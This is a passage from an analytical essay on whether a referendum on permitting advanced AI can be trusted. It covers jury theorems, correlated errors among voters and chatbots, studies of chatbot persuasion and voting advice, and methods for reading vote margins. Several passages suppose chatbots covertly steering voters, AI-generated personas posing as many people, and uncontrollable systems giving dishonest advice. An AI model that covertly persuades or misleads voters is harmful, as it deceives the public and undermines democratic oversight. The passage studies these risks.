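Above the threshold, the majority in a very large electorate votes as the adviser does, so it is exactly as reliable as the adviser. Whether this is bad depends on how reliable the majority would otherwise be. Suppose the adviser is right 80 percent of the time, 10 percent of voters copy it, and voters are otherwise independent. If the voters' own competence is 0.55, the adviser reduces the majority's reliability from almost 100 percent to 80 percent. If their own competence is 0.45, the adviser raises it from almost zero to 80 percent.

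The adviser could also help the voters in the shared-evidence example, whose majority is right 70 percent of the time. If a fifth of them copied an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, their majority would also be right 80 percent of the time. But an adviser who had read only the same evidence would probably be wrong in much the same cases as the voters, and so is unlikely to do that much better than their majority.

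A good average record is therefore not enough to make an adviser safe to follow, because the country needs to know how the adviser performs when the public evidence is misleading. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study a system in which people can hand their votes to others before a public report comes out. They prove that giving votes to people with higher average competence can make the group less reliable. Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. Ordinary voters ignore it and are right with probability 0.6. Specialists rely on it and are right with probability 0.95 if it is accurate and 0.4 if it is misleading, which averages 0.675. A large body of specialists would be right only about half the time, while a large body of ordinary voters would almost always be right.

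Having several advisers offers some protection, but only if some are right when others are wrong. If voters' own competence is 0.55 and 20 percent of them copy an adviser who is right, more than 25 percent must copy a rival who is wrong before the majority gets the answer wrong.

### Do voters follow chatbots?

AI chatbots could become opinion leaders of this kind, because a handful of systems answer questions for the whole country. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, or roughly a fifth of all adults. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters in the midterm elections who asked AI to research their ballot or even choose a candidate. A fifth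 is more than twice the 9 percent in the example, but many people who look something up with a chatbot would never vote as it recommends.

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's minds once a conversation begins. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they can do this better than expert humans. Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. They reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026).

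Most of these studies pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, built a chatbot for them and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

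The researchers treated one survey item, a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

Hidden persuasion failed mainly because basic income seldom came up in conversation. The researchers had chosen the topic partly because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered it.

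Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This seems right for an obscure policy, but in the weeks before a referendum on whether to permit advanced AI, many people would have a reason to ask a chatbot about it directly. The chatbot would not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, so the result for open conversations could be more relevant.

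The 21-point figure probably exaggerates the lasting effect, though, because the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. In a separate test where the chatbot presented social media favourably, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks. Real chatbots also don't usually have instructions to change the user's mind.

Suppose nevertheless that 55 percent of voters favour the correct alternative, and that an open conversation with a chatbot on the wrong side would win over 21 percent of them. The wrong side needs one in eleven of the correct voters to switch, so about 43 percent of them would need to have such a conversation. That is a large share, but it is conceivable now that half of adults use chatbots. The hidden arguments, with an effect of 1 point, could change only a very close result.

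AI can also influence voters who never use a chatbot. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) describes a fictional 2029 campaign in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue for a ballot proposal in thousands of online forums. The scenario shows how one source could pose as many people. A voter who hears the same opinion from fifty apparent strangers may reasonably count it as fifty pieces of evidence, even though one source produced them all.

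### How good is the advice?

In the opinion-leader model, the outcome depends on whether the adviser is right. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this for ordinary party politics. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash information about 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election: each person's views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini then recommended a party for each person. The researchers compared its recommendation with the party the person had voted for and with the result of a simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties' positions.

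Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70 percent of voters. It recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen for a slim majority, and a party further away in only a little over 10 percent of cases. People with little education or interest in politics had the most to gain. This suggests that a chatbot could raise the competence of the voters who know least, at least when the correct choice is the party that best matches what the voter already wants.

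But Gemini's mistakes did not cancel out. It recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and it almost never recommended two of the smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. If 6,022 human advisers had each made their own mistakes, we would expect many of those mistakes to cancel out, whereas a single system that advises everyone repeats the same ones. Atkinson and Saproza add that the source of the bias is hard to trace, while traditional voting-advice websites usually publish their methods. Their audit covers one model and three issues, so other chatbots may lean differently.

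Voters could protect themselves by asking several chatbots if other chatbots did lean differently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro compares with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging three models with this correlation reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were uncorrelated.

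Some of that correlation would exist even without shared bias. When a fair coin lands heads, everyone who gave heads a 50 percent chance has the same forecast error. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", and surprising events alone do not explain that.

Newer models forecast much better than Spiro's, but their errors may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. One benign explanation is that good models rule out the implausible answers and are left with the same plausible but wrong one. Whatever the cause, when two such models are both wrong, a voter who consults them is more likely to get the same wrong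 answer from each.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no more than he would expect from people learning the truth over time. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are much more skilled than most voters.

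Before ChatGPT, the pattern of human errors across five subject areas already resembled that of the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models picked up their biases from human writing. Five areas are too few to be confident, but if he is right, a chatbot may share the public's mistakes instead of correcting them.

### The case for listening to AI

The strongest evidence in favour of AI advisers comes from recent forecasting contests. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters at Metaculus competed as a team against the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes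 a similar result on a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

The best programs are therefore probably much better forecasters than the typical voter. If they were as good at judging the referendum as they are at forecasting, many citizens would be wise to follow them, even though their votes would no longer be independent. A majority that copies an adviser with a competence of 0.9 is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the shared-evidence example.

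The quality of the advisers matters more here than their number. Wilson found that the best ten AI programs almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed them by about 12 points. A voter who consults whichever chatbot is on their phone may get much worse advice than the best ten would give.

It is also uncertain how far this success extends. The contest questions resolve within months, and anyone can check the answers. They concern events such as company announcements and sales figures, which usually have plenty of relevant history. No contest has yet scored forecasts of what happens after a country permits machines that outperform its experts at nearly everything. Dietrich's dilemma applies to advisers as well as voters. A program may be right about most questions like those in the contests and still be wrong about a particular question on which the available evidence is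 misleading.

### When AI advises on AI

In this referendum, the adviser would also be a product of the industry whose future is at stake. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they thought AI companies were more likely to steer users towards policies the companies favour than to take sides on abortion. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied basic income as a response to job losses from AI. Whether to permit the training of more powerful AI matters far more to these companies than basic income does.

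A company could change the advice millions of people receive by altering its chatbot once. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy. If a chatbot slightly favored some arguments when people asked it about AI, the bias would be much harder to spot.

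It isn't obvious which way such a bias would go. Most developers would presumably gain from permission, and if so, switching from one company's chatbot to another's would not reduce the bias much. But a company already selling a profitable system might prefer a ban on training anything better. Developers may also tell their chatbots to stay neutral. In 2024, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates. However, Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed.

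The adviser might also be least reliable when the danger is greatest, even if no company intends to mislead anyone. The main reason to forbid the technology would be that developers can't reliably control how their systems behave. If that is true, they also can't be sure that their systems give voters honest advice. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability 0.95 when "permit" is correct but only 0.3 when "forbid" is correct, and "permit" is correct in 80 percent of cases like this. Its overall competence is high, at 0.82, but an electorate that follows its advice would choose "permit" in 70 percent of the cases where "forbid" is correct.

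Altman recommends independent audits of AI systems, as well as AI platforms run in the public interest. Both would probably help, but advice on whether to permit transformative AI would be harder to audit than advice on German party politics. Atkinson and Saproza could compare Gemini's advice with experts' ratings of where the parties stood, but there is no comparable standard for transformative AI. Auditors could still test for favouritism. For instance, they could describe an unnamed technology with certain risks and benefits, ask the chatbot whether a country should permit it, and see whether the answer changes when they reveal that the technology is AI.

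## Can competence be known when a question has no precedent?

Testing a chatbot for favouritism can show that its advice is biased, but not how often the advice is right. Measuring that requires a track record, and no voter, expert or chatbot has one for deciding whether to permit machines that exceed human experts. We can only estimate their competence from similar questions, and the estimate depends heavily on which questions we choose.

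### Which questions are similar?

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. An insurer who wants to know a 50-year-old man's chance of dying this year gets one figure from the records of all men his age, a higher one from those of smokers and a lower one from those of marathon runners. If he is a smoker who runs marathons, the insurer may have too few cases like his to calculate a reliable figure.

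The psychologist Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, mentions two questions about capital cities. People tend to answer correctly when choosing between Oslo and Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but incorrectly when choosing between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Someone who didn't know the answers would have put both questions in the same class. We can assign the Australian question to the class of questions about countries whose most famous city is not the capital only because we already know the capital.

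Suppose historians could agree on which side was right in 200 past referendums, and an average of 58 percent of voters had chosen that side. In the 20 of those referendums that were about technology, the average was 53 percent. In the four about technologies that divided the experts, it was 46 percent. The AI referendum belongs to all three classes. It most resembles the referendums in the narrowest class, but that average is based on only four cases, and a fifth in which 70 percent of voters were right would raise it to about 51 percent.

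The millions of votes cast each time don't help much. A large turnout gives a very precise measure of competence on one question, but when we predict competence on the next question, our sample size is the number of past questions, which here is four.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that people are right more often than wrong across all conceivable judgment tasks, and across many other large classes of them. That would be some reason for optimism about a question we knew nothing else about, but we know that this one reached a ballot. Referendums tend to be held on questions that divide opinion. A parliament rarely holds one on whether to permit a new kind of bicycle helmet, because hardly anyone disagrees. Voters' record on easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to their competence on divisive ones. Dietrich suggests that finding out whether voters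 are competent on a particular problem may be even harder than finding the correct answer to it.

### Reading a result when competence is known

Perhaps the vote itself could tell us whether to trust it. If we knew the voters' competence, it could. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the formula, which generalizes one of Condorcet's. If every voter has competence $p$, votes independently and is equally competent whichever alternative is correct, then

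$$\text{odds that the winner is correct} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the winner's votes minus the loser's. The prior odds are the odds we would have given before seeing the result.

A vote for an alternative is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely if that alternative is correct as if it is wrong, where $p$ is the voter's competence. A vote against it is equally strong evidence that it is wrong, so each opposing vote cancels one supporting vote and only the surplus counts. At a competence of 0.51, each surplus vote multiplies the odds by 51/49, or about 1.04. If 1,001 people vote and "permit" wins by 551 to 450, the surplus is 101. If the odds were even before the vote, the odds that "permit" is correct are now about 57 to 1, a probability of 0.983.

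The formula uses the winner's margin in votes, not the size of the electorate or the winner's share. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes to convict by 507 to 493. The second verdict is slightly more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 rather than 12, though most people would trust the first more. In his later work, Condorcet also usually described majorities by their margin, for example as a majority of eight rather than of two-thirds.

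The formula gives strange results for a national referendum. If thirty million people with a competence of 0.51 vote and "permit" wins by 600 votes, the odds that "permit" is correct are about 27 billion to 1, though most people would call the result a tie. But at that competence, the correct side would be expected to lead by about 600,000 votes, and the chance of a lead as small as 600 is negligible. Such a result would be strong evidence that competence is not 0.51.

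### Reading a result when competence is unknown

Suppose we don't know the voters' competence. It is 0.55 if the shared evidence favors the right answer and 0.45 if it is misleading, and before the vote we think 0.55 is twice as likely as 0.45. Thirty million people vote, and "permit" wins with 55 percent.

Either "permit" is correct and competence is 0.55, or "forbid" is correct and competence is 0.45. We would expect 55 percent of people to vote for "permit" in both cases, so the result can't help us choose between them. Before the vote, we thought the first case was twice as likely as the second, and we should still think so. The probability that the winner is correct is therefore 2/3.

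A larger electorate would not improve on this. With the same assumptions and a margin of $m$ votes, the exact odds are

$$\frac{2R+1}{2+R}, \qquad R = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{m}.$$

A margin of one vote gives a probability of 0.517 that the winner is correct, and a margin of 11 gives 0.634. By a margin of 101, the 551 to 450 result, the probability has reached 0.667, and larger margins do not raise it. Thirty million voters who divide in the same proportion therefore give the same probability as a thousand.

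The same conclusion holds for figures other than 0.55 and 0.45. If the winning side in a large electorate gets a share $s$ of the vote, competence is very close to either $s$ or $1-s$, but the result doesn't show which. The odds that the winner is correct are therefore the odds we would have given, before the vote, that competence was near $s$ rather than near $1-s$. If we had no idea which was more likely, the probability that the winner is correct is still 50 percent after the vote.

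### When the assumptions fail

This calculation assumes that the two alternatives were equally likely to be correct beforehand. Suppose instead that an observer has studied the safety tests and thinks "forbid" is four times as likely to be correct as "permit". If competence is known to be 0.51, a 551 to 450 vote for "permit" should lead them to favour "permit" by about 14 to 1. If competence is uncertain, and 0.55 is only twice as likely as 0.45, the same vote should leave them still favouring "forbid" by 2 to 1.

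The other assumption is that voters are equally competent whichever alternative is correct. List shows that without this assumption, the margin alone no longer determines how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose people are inclined to like new technology, so that 70 percent vote for "permit" if it is correct and 40 percent do if it is wrong. Their competence is then 0.7 in one case and 0.6 in the other, above 1/2 in both. If "permit" wins by 551 votes to 450, its 55 percent share is roughly halfway between the two expected shares. But the random scatter is slightly wider around 40 percent than around 70 percent, so a share this far from both is less improbable if "permit" is wrong. If both alternatives were equally likely to be correct before the vote, List's formula gives odds of about 35 to 1 that "forbid" is correct.

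So a majority for "permit" can be strong evidence for "forbid", even when every voter is competent and independent. The break-even share in this example is about 55.3 percent. To find it for a real referendum, we would need to know what share of people would vote for the technology if it were dangerous, and nobody has observed that either.

### Learning competence from the vote

Romeijn and Atkinson (2011), in *Learning juror competence*, also treat competence as unknown and use the vote to estimate it, but they reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They infer how hard the question was from how the votes split. If ten jurors each have a competence of 0.6, they will all be right only about once in 165 cases, so a unanimous verdict suggests that they found the question easier than a competence of 0.6 implies. If a hundred jurors split 56 to 44, they probably found the question hard.

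In an earlier version of their paper, *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (2009), Romeijn and Atkinson treat every competence between 1/2 and 1 as equally likely before the vote. On that assumption, the unanimous jury of ten is right with probability 0.9995, and the divided jury of a hundred with probability 0.8839, although the larger jury has the larger margin. As a jury grows, the probability that the majority is right falls towards 1/2 if the margin in votes stays fixed, but rises towards 1 if the majority's share of the vote stays fixed above one-half.

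These results fit ordinary intuition much better than the original formula does. But Romeijn and Atkinson's prior rules out any competence below 1/2, and for an unprecedented question this is the very thing in doubt. The table shows the probability that the winner is correct under three views of competence, always starting from even odds:

| Result | Known to be 0.51 | Unknown, but above 1/2 | 0.55 twice as likely as 0.45 |
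| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 0 | 0.599 | 0.9995 | 0.627 |
| 56 to 44 | 0.618 | 0.884 | 0.639 |
| 551 to 450 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.667 |
| 16.5 million to 13.5 million | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.667 |

Competence is unknown in both of the last two columns, so their results for large electorates differ only because one allows for the possibility that most voters are wrong and the other doesn't. Romeijn and Atkinson have a good method for learning how difficult a question is, but it assumes that voters do better than chance, and testing that assumption requires other evidence.

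### What a landslide adds

A larger majority is more convincing if we think that voters are seldom wrong in overwhelming numbers. For example, someone might think a 55 percent majority is only twice as likely to be right as wrong, but a 90 percent majority is ten times as likely to be right as wrong.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports a computer simulation of voters who reason perfectly from private evidence. Individual voters were right 75 percent of the time, and majorities 86 percent of the time. Majorities of 90 percent were right about 90 percent of the time, but majorities of 55 percent did little better than chance. Sampling error did not cause this difference, so adding voters would not have removed it. However, the exact figures depend on how the simulation generated its questions, and a real landslide can also come from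 a single misleading source that reached nearly everyone.

This gives some support to requiring a supermajority before permitting transformative AI. If competence is known, such a rule makes little sense. List points out that a fixed proportion, such as 60 percent, will almost always block a correct proposal in a large electorate whose competence is 0.55. He recommends a fixed margin of votes instead. In one of his examples, jurors have a competence of 0.6, the probability of guilt before the vote is one in a thousand, and the court wants to be 99 percent sure of guilt. The court needs a margin of 29 votes, which is a unanimous vote in a jury of 29 but only about 52.5 percent in a jury of 600.

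When voters' competence is unknown, the share who support a proposal matters again, and a country could reasonably require a share at which it thinks voters are much more likely to be right than wrong. But it would have to base that threshold on its prior opinion of voters, and a correct proposal with 55 percent support would still fail. A supermajority rule is therefore easier to justify as a way to reduce the chance of adopting a wrong proposal than as a way to make decisions more accurate.

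### Confident people and misleading questions

Even if the result of a vote can't reveal voters' competence, how they answer might. For instance, people who know the answer might be more confident than people who are guessing. Koriat tested whether following the more confident person leads to better decisions.

In Koriat's first study, 38 people working alone judged which of two visual displays contained an odd item and rated their confidence in each answer from 50 to 100 percent. Koriat then paired people with similar scores, who never met, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 67.8 percent for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9 percent. A second study got similar results with questions about which of two European countries was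 larger or had more people.

Koriat then reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. These experiments deliberately included many pairs that fool most people. The 39 simulated pairs of participants produced these results:

| Percentage of answers correct | Most people right | Most people wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better member of the pair | 82.5 | 26.6 |
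| More confident member on each item | 85.9 | 19.9 |

On the misleading items, it was best to follow the *less* confident member, who was right 31.9 percent of the time. Koriat found the same reversal for general-knowledge questions.

His explanation is that people answer by sampling from a stock of considerations that they largely share with everyone else. They feel confident when nearly all the considerations that come to mind favour one answer, so their confidence reflects how popular that answer is, even if they don't know what other people said. Confident people therefore tend to be right when the shared considerations favour the truth and wrong when they don't.

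In the AI referendum, these considerations might include films about robots, daily experience with helpful chatbots and the general history of technology. If they all happened to favour the wrong side, the people who felt surest would tend to be on that side. An official who gave extra weight to strong convictions would then make the result worse.

Anyone can follow confident people before the truth is known. In Koriat's data, following the more confident member of a pair works better than following the better-performing member as long as fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. It is harder to decide what to do about a particular question. Koriat identified the misleading items by looking up the answers, and he notes that an observer who can't tell them from ordinary ones can't correct for them. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig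 called it a tantalizing question for future research whether any cue could reveal in advance that a problem will mislead the crowd.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues propose asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes overall.

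One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because they knew it as a large and historic city in that state. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg voted no, but they expected to be in the minority because they could see why others would say yes. The people who voted yes mostly expected everyone to agree with them. As a result, the average predicted share of "yes" votes was higher than the actual share, which made "no" surprisingly popular.

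To see why this can work, imagine that 60 percent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent would if it were. A majority votes yes in both cases. If people know these two percentages but are unsure which case is true, they will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. The actual yes vote is 60 percent, which is lower than the average prediction, so the method chooses "no".

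No method that relies only on votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer, even if voters are perfectly rational. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions. On both, two-thirds of voters say yes with 67 percent confidence, and the other third say no with 83 percent confidence. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, but the votes and confidence levels are identical, so nobody could use them to tell the questions apart. The voters' predictions of how others will vote do differ. On average, they expect 81 percent of people to say yes to the first question and 42 percent to the second. The actual share, 67 percent, is lower than predicted on the first question and higher than predicted on the second.

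The researchers tested the method on 490 items in seven small studies. Three groups of 32 to 51 students and others at American universities judged whether the largest city in each of the 50 states was its capital. Thirty-nine people recruited online answered 80 general-knowledge questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from pictures whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Across all items, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3 percent less often than the majority answer. The reduction in errors was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where people's predictions were mostly close to an even split.

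The art study shows how a majority can be right less often than its average member. Experts know that most artworks are cheap, so they hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. Each expert sensibly took the rarity of expensive art into account, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every expert. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by accepting a work as expensive if about a quarter of the experts thought it was.

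Most new technologies have not caused a catastrophe, so many people might vote to permit AI for that reason alone. Their votes, all based on the same general point, could outnumber those of a minority with specific evidence of danger. A widely shared fear of machines could also lead a majority to outvote people with specific evidence of safety.

Unlike a forecasting contest, the method doesn't require an answer key or a record on earlier questions, so a government could in principle use it before the truth is known. Prelec and colleagues intend it for such cases, including legal disputes and unique policy questions. But it would have at least three difficulties in this referendum.

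The first difficulty is that voters are supposed to know roughly how the vote would go if each alternative were correct. People can imagine this for Pennsylvania because they know what mistake an uninformed person would make. It is much harder to estimate what share of the country would vote for "permit" if advanced AI were controllable, and what share would if it weren't. Newspapers would also publish polls throughout the campaign. If the last poll showed 55 percent for "permit", nearly everyone would predict about 55 percent, and any difference between the predicted and actual vote would mostly reflect polling error. The government could avoid this by asking a random sample of people before any polls appeared.

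Campaigns could also manipulate the method by telling supporters to predict a very low vote for their own side, which would make that side look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a formula that rewards honest answers. That might work for a panel of a few hundred, but voters who care about the outcome could easily give up a small payment to influence the result.

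Even if none of this went wrong, the method would find only the best answer given the evidence people have, and that answer will be misleading if the evidence is. Prelec and colleagues therefore recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence". They also tested the method only on questions with known answers, because they couldn't have scored it otherwise. Trusting it on AI requires assuming that the AI question resembles the test questions in the relevant respects, which is the reference-class problem again.

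### Why a small group can do better

Another response is to accept that we can't tell whether a question is misleading, and to choose a group size that does reasonably well either way. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) studied this in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, using mathematics and computer simulations. They assumed that a group faces mostly easy questions and a few so difficult that most members get them wrong. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, randomly chosen groups of about five to seven people often do best under these conditions.

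Suppose four questions in five are easy, with a competence of 0.9, and the fifth is misleading, with a competence of 0.4. A person chosen at random is right 80 percent of the time. Five people voting by majority are right 85.7 percent of the time, and seven are right 85.6 percent of the time. With 101 people the figure is down to 80.4 percent, and a national electorate is right in almost exactly 80 percent of cases, no more than the one random person. (This mixture violates the assumption of the competence-sensitive theorem that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, so larger groups need not be better.)

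Five people are enough to get nearly every easy question right. On misleading questions, a group that small is right 32 percent of the time, because it sometimes happens to have a majority who know better. A large group reflects the opinion of the whole population and is practically never right on these questions. Many real committees are roughly as small as the five-person group, perhaps for other reasons. Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2017) give typical sizes of 6 to 15 for juries and 5 to 12 for central bank boards.

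This approach could work before the truth is known, since it requires only an estimate of how often questions are misleading and how competent people are on each kind. However, a small group has the advantage only if the easy questions are very easy. If competence is 0.55 on four questions in five and 0.45 on the fifth, five people are right only 55.6 percent of the time, while a national electorate is right 80 percent of the time. These figures seem more realistic for a technical question on which few people do much better than chance.

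Galesic does not think the results count against referendums in general. Like Muirhead, she doubts that policy choices always have a right answer, and she thinks everyone's opinion about the direction of their country should count. She recommends moderately sized groups when experts are deciding questions on which everyone could agree, at least afterwards, that one choice was better.

### Learning from mistakes

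The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) that it is a mistake to judge a democracy by treating the vote as a single event, as we have so far. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought of policies as experiments. Citizens in different situations notice different effects of a policy and report them through newspapers, petitions, protests and elections. The government then changes the policy or is voted out, and Condorcet's theorem includes none of these steps.

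Anderson gives the example of community forestry groups in South Asia, many of which excluded women from their decisions. Women collected much of the firewood and knew a lot about the forests, so groups that didn't hear from them made rules that worked badly. Adding more men who voted independently would not have supplied what the women knew.

If Anderson is right, a country doesn't need to know its voters' competence in advance. Voters who are bad at predicting a policy's effects may still be quite good at recognizing them. A country that chooses a policy by tossing a coin starts with a 50 percent chance of being wrong. If it has a 60 percent chance each year of noticing and correcting a mistake, and never abandons a good policy, the chance that it still has the wrong policy after five years is about half of one percent.

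Voters could correct much of what people worry about with AI in this way. If wages fall, people will notice, and the country can raise taxes on the owners or restrict some uses of the technology. The feedback might be slow and voters might blame the wrong cause, but they could vote again.

Anderson's argument is weaker if a mistake destroys the ability to correct it. Suppose the same country wrongly permits a dangerous system that has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. If the country has a 60 percent chance of noticing the danger in each year without a disaster, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 8 percent. But if the system gives no warning before the disaster, the country cannot notice the danger in time, the disaster will eventually happen, and Anderson's argument does not help. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether small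 failures would come before large ones and whether people would recognize them.

A decision can also become irreversible without a disaster. Once a company has trained a system, someone may steal or publish it, and a later vote can't remove every copy. Businesses and hospitals may come to depend on it. A country that permits the technology for five years may no longer be able to forbid it without intolerable disruption.

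Prohibition looks easier to reverse, since the country can hold another referendum, and this is an advantage when competence is unknown. But people whom new medicines would have saved may die in the meantime, and their deaths are irreversible too. A ban also produces less feedback about the technology it forbids.

Whether a country should wait depends mostly on what it would learn in the meantime. Suppose permitting the technology has a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 50. Permitting it now is worth 4 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 9. If the year would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 8.1, because the country would permit it only if it were safe. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 3.1. The country should therefore wait if it has more than about an 18 percent chance of learning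 whether the technology is safe. On these figures, a one-year ban could be much better than immediate permission if the country funded safety research, but would be slightly worse if nobody studied the problem.

Testing weaker systems first is one way to get feedback before an irreversible step, and it could also provide some of the missing evidence about voters' competence. A country that voted on several such systems and observed the results could check how often its voters had been right, much as forecasters' records on AI provide some evidence of their competence. But voters could have a good record on systems that people were able to control and still be wrong about the first one that people can't.

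## How much do voters know, and do their errors cancel out?

Voters don't yet have a record on AI, so the closest evidence of their competence is research on what they know about politics in general. Social scientists have studied this for more than seventy years and mostly agree that voters know little. They disagree about how much harm this does once an election combines millions of votes.

### What the surveys find

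In August 2026, 65 percent of American adults could name all three branches of their government, according to *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026). A year earlier 70 percent could, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance. In 2016 only about 25 percent could, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans’ Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining*. When the 2026 survey asked people to name First Amendment rights, 73 percent named freedom of speech, 43 percent named freedom of religion, and 12 percent named the right to petition the government. Nearly a quarter could name none of the five rights it protects.

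Some of the gaps concern which part of government holds which powers. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, found that 54 percent of Americans did not know that only Congress can declare war.

Voters may lack opinions as well as facts. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey that put the same policy questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed their answers between interviews about as often as if they had tossed a coin each time. Converse concluded in 1964 that they had no real opinion and answered because they were asked.

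In 1996, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter published what became the standard account of political knowledge. They divided it into the rules of government, the issues of the day, and people and parties. According to Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* (2024), they found that people who know a lot about one area tend to know a lot about the others, so a five-question quiz works about as well as a much longer one. Knowledge also tends to be higher among people who are white, educated, older and male. This matters for the jury theorem because members of a group that lacks the same knowledge may also make the same mistakes.

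Voters who want to control policy through an election must know that an issue exists, have a position on it and know where the candidates stand. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that they must also understand which of the available policies would advance their goals. Referendum voters don't need to know where candidates stand, but Somin's requirement is harder for them to meet because they choose the policy themselves instead of electing someone to work it out for them.

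### Why it can make sense not to know

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that much of this ignorance is rational, because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that learning is not worth the effort. Somin has since made the idea central to his account of political ignorance.

Imagine a citizen who expects 30 million other people to vote in the AI referendum, and who thinks that "permit" could get any share between 45 and 55 percent with equal probability. The chance that the others tie exactly, so that this citizen's vote decides the result, is about one in three million. Suppose the right result is worth \$100,000 to the citizen, and a month of study would raise their competence from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected benefit of studying is then

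$$\$100{,}000 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{3{,}000{,}000},$$

or about a third of a cent. Even someone who values the right result at \$10 million, perhaps because they think AI might kill them, would gain only about 33 cents.

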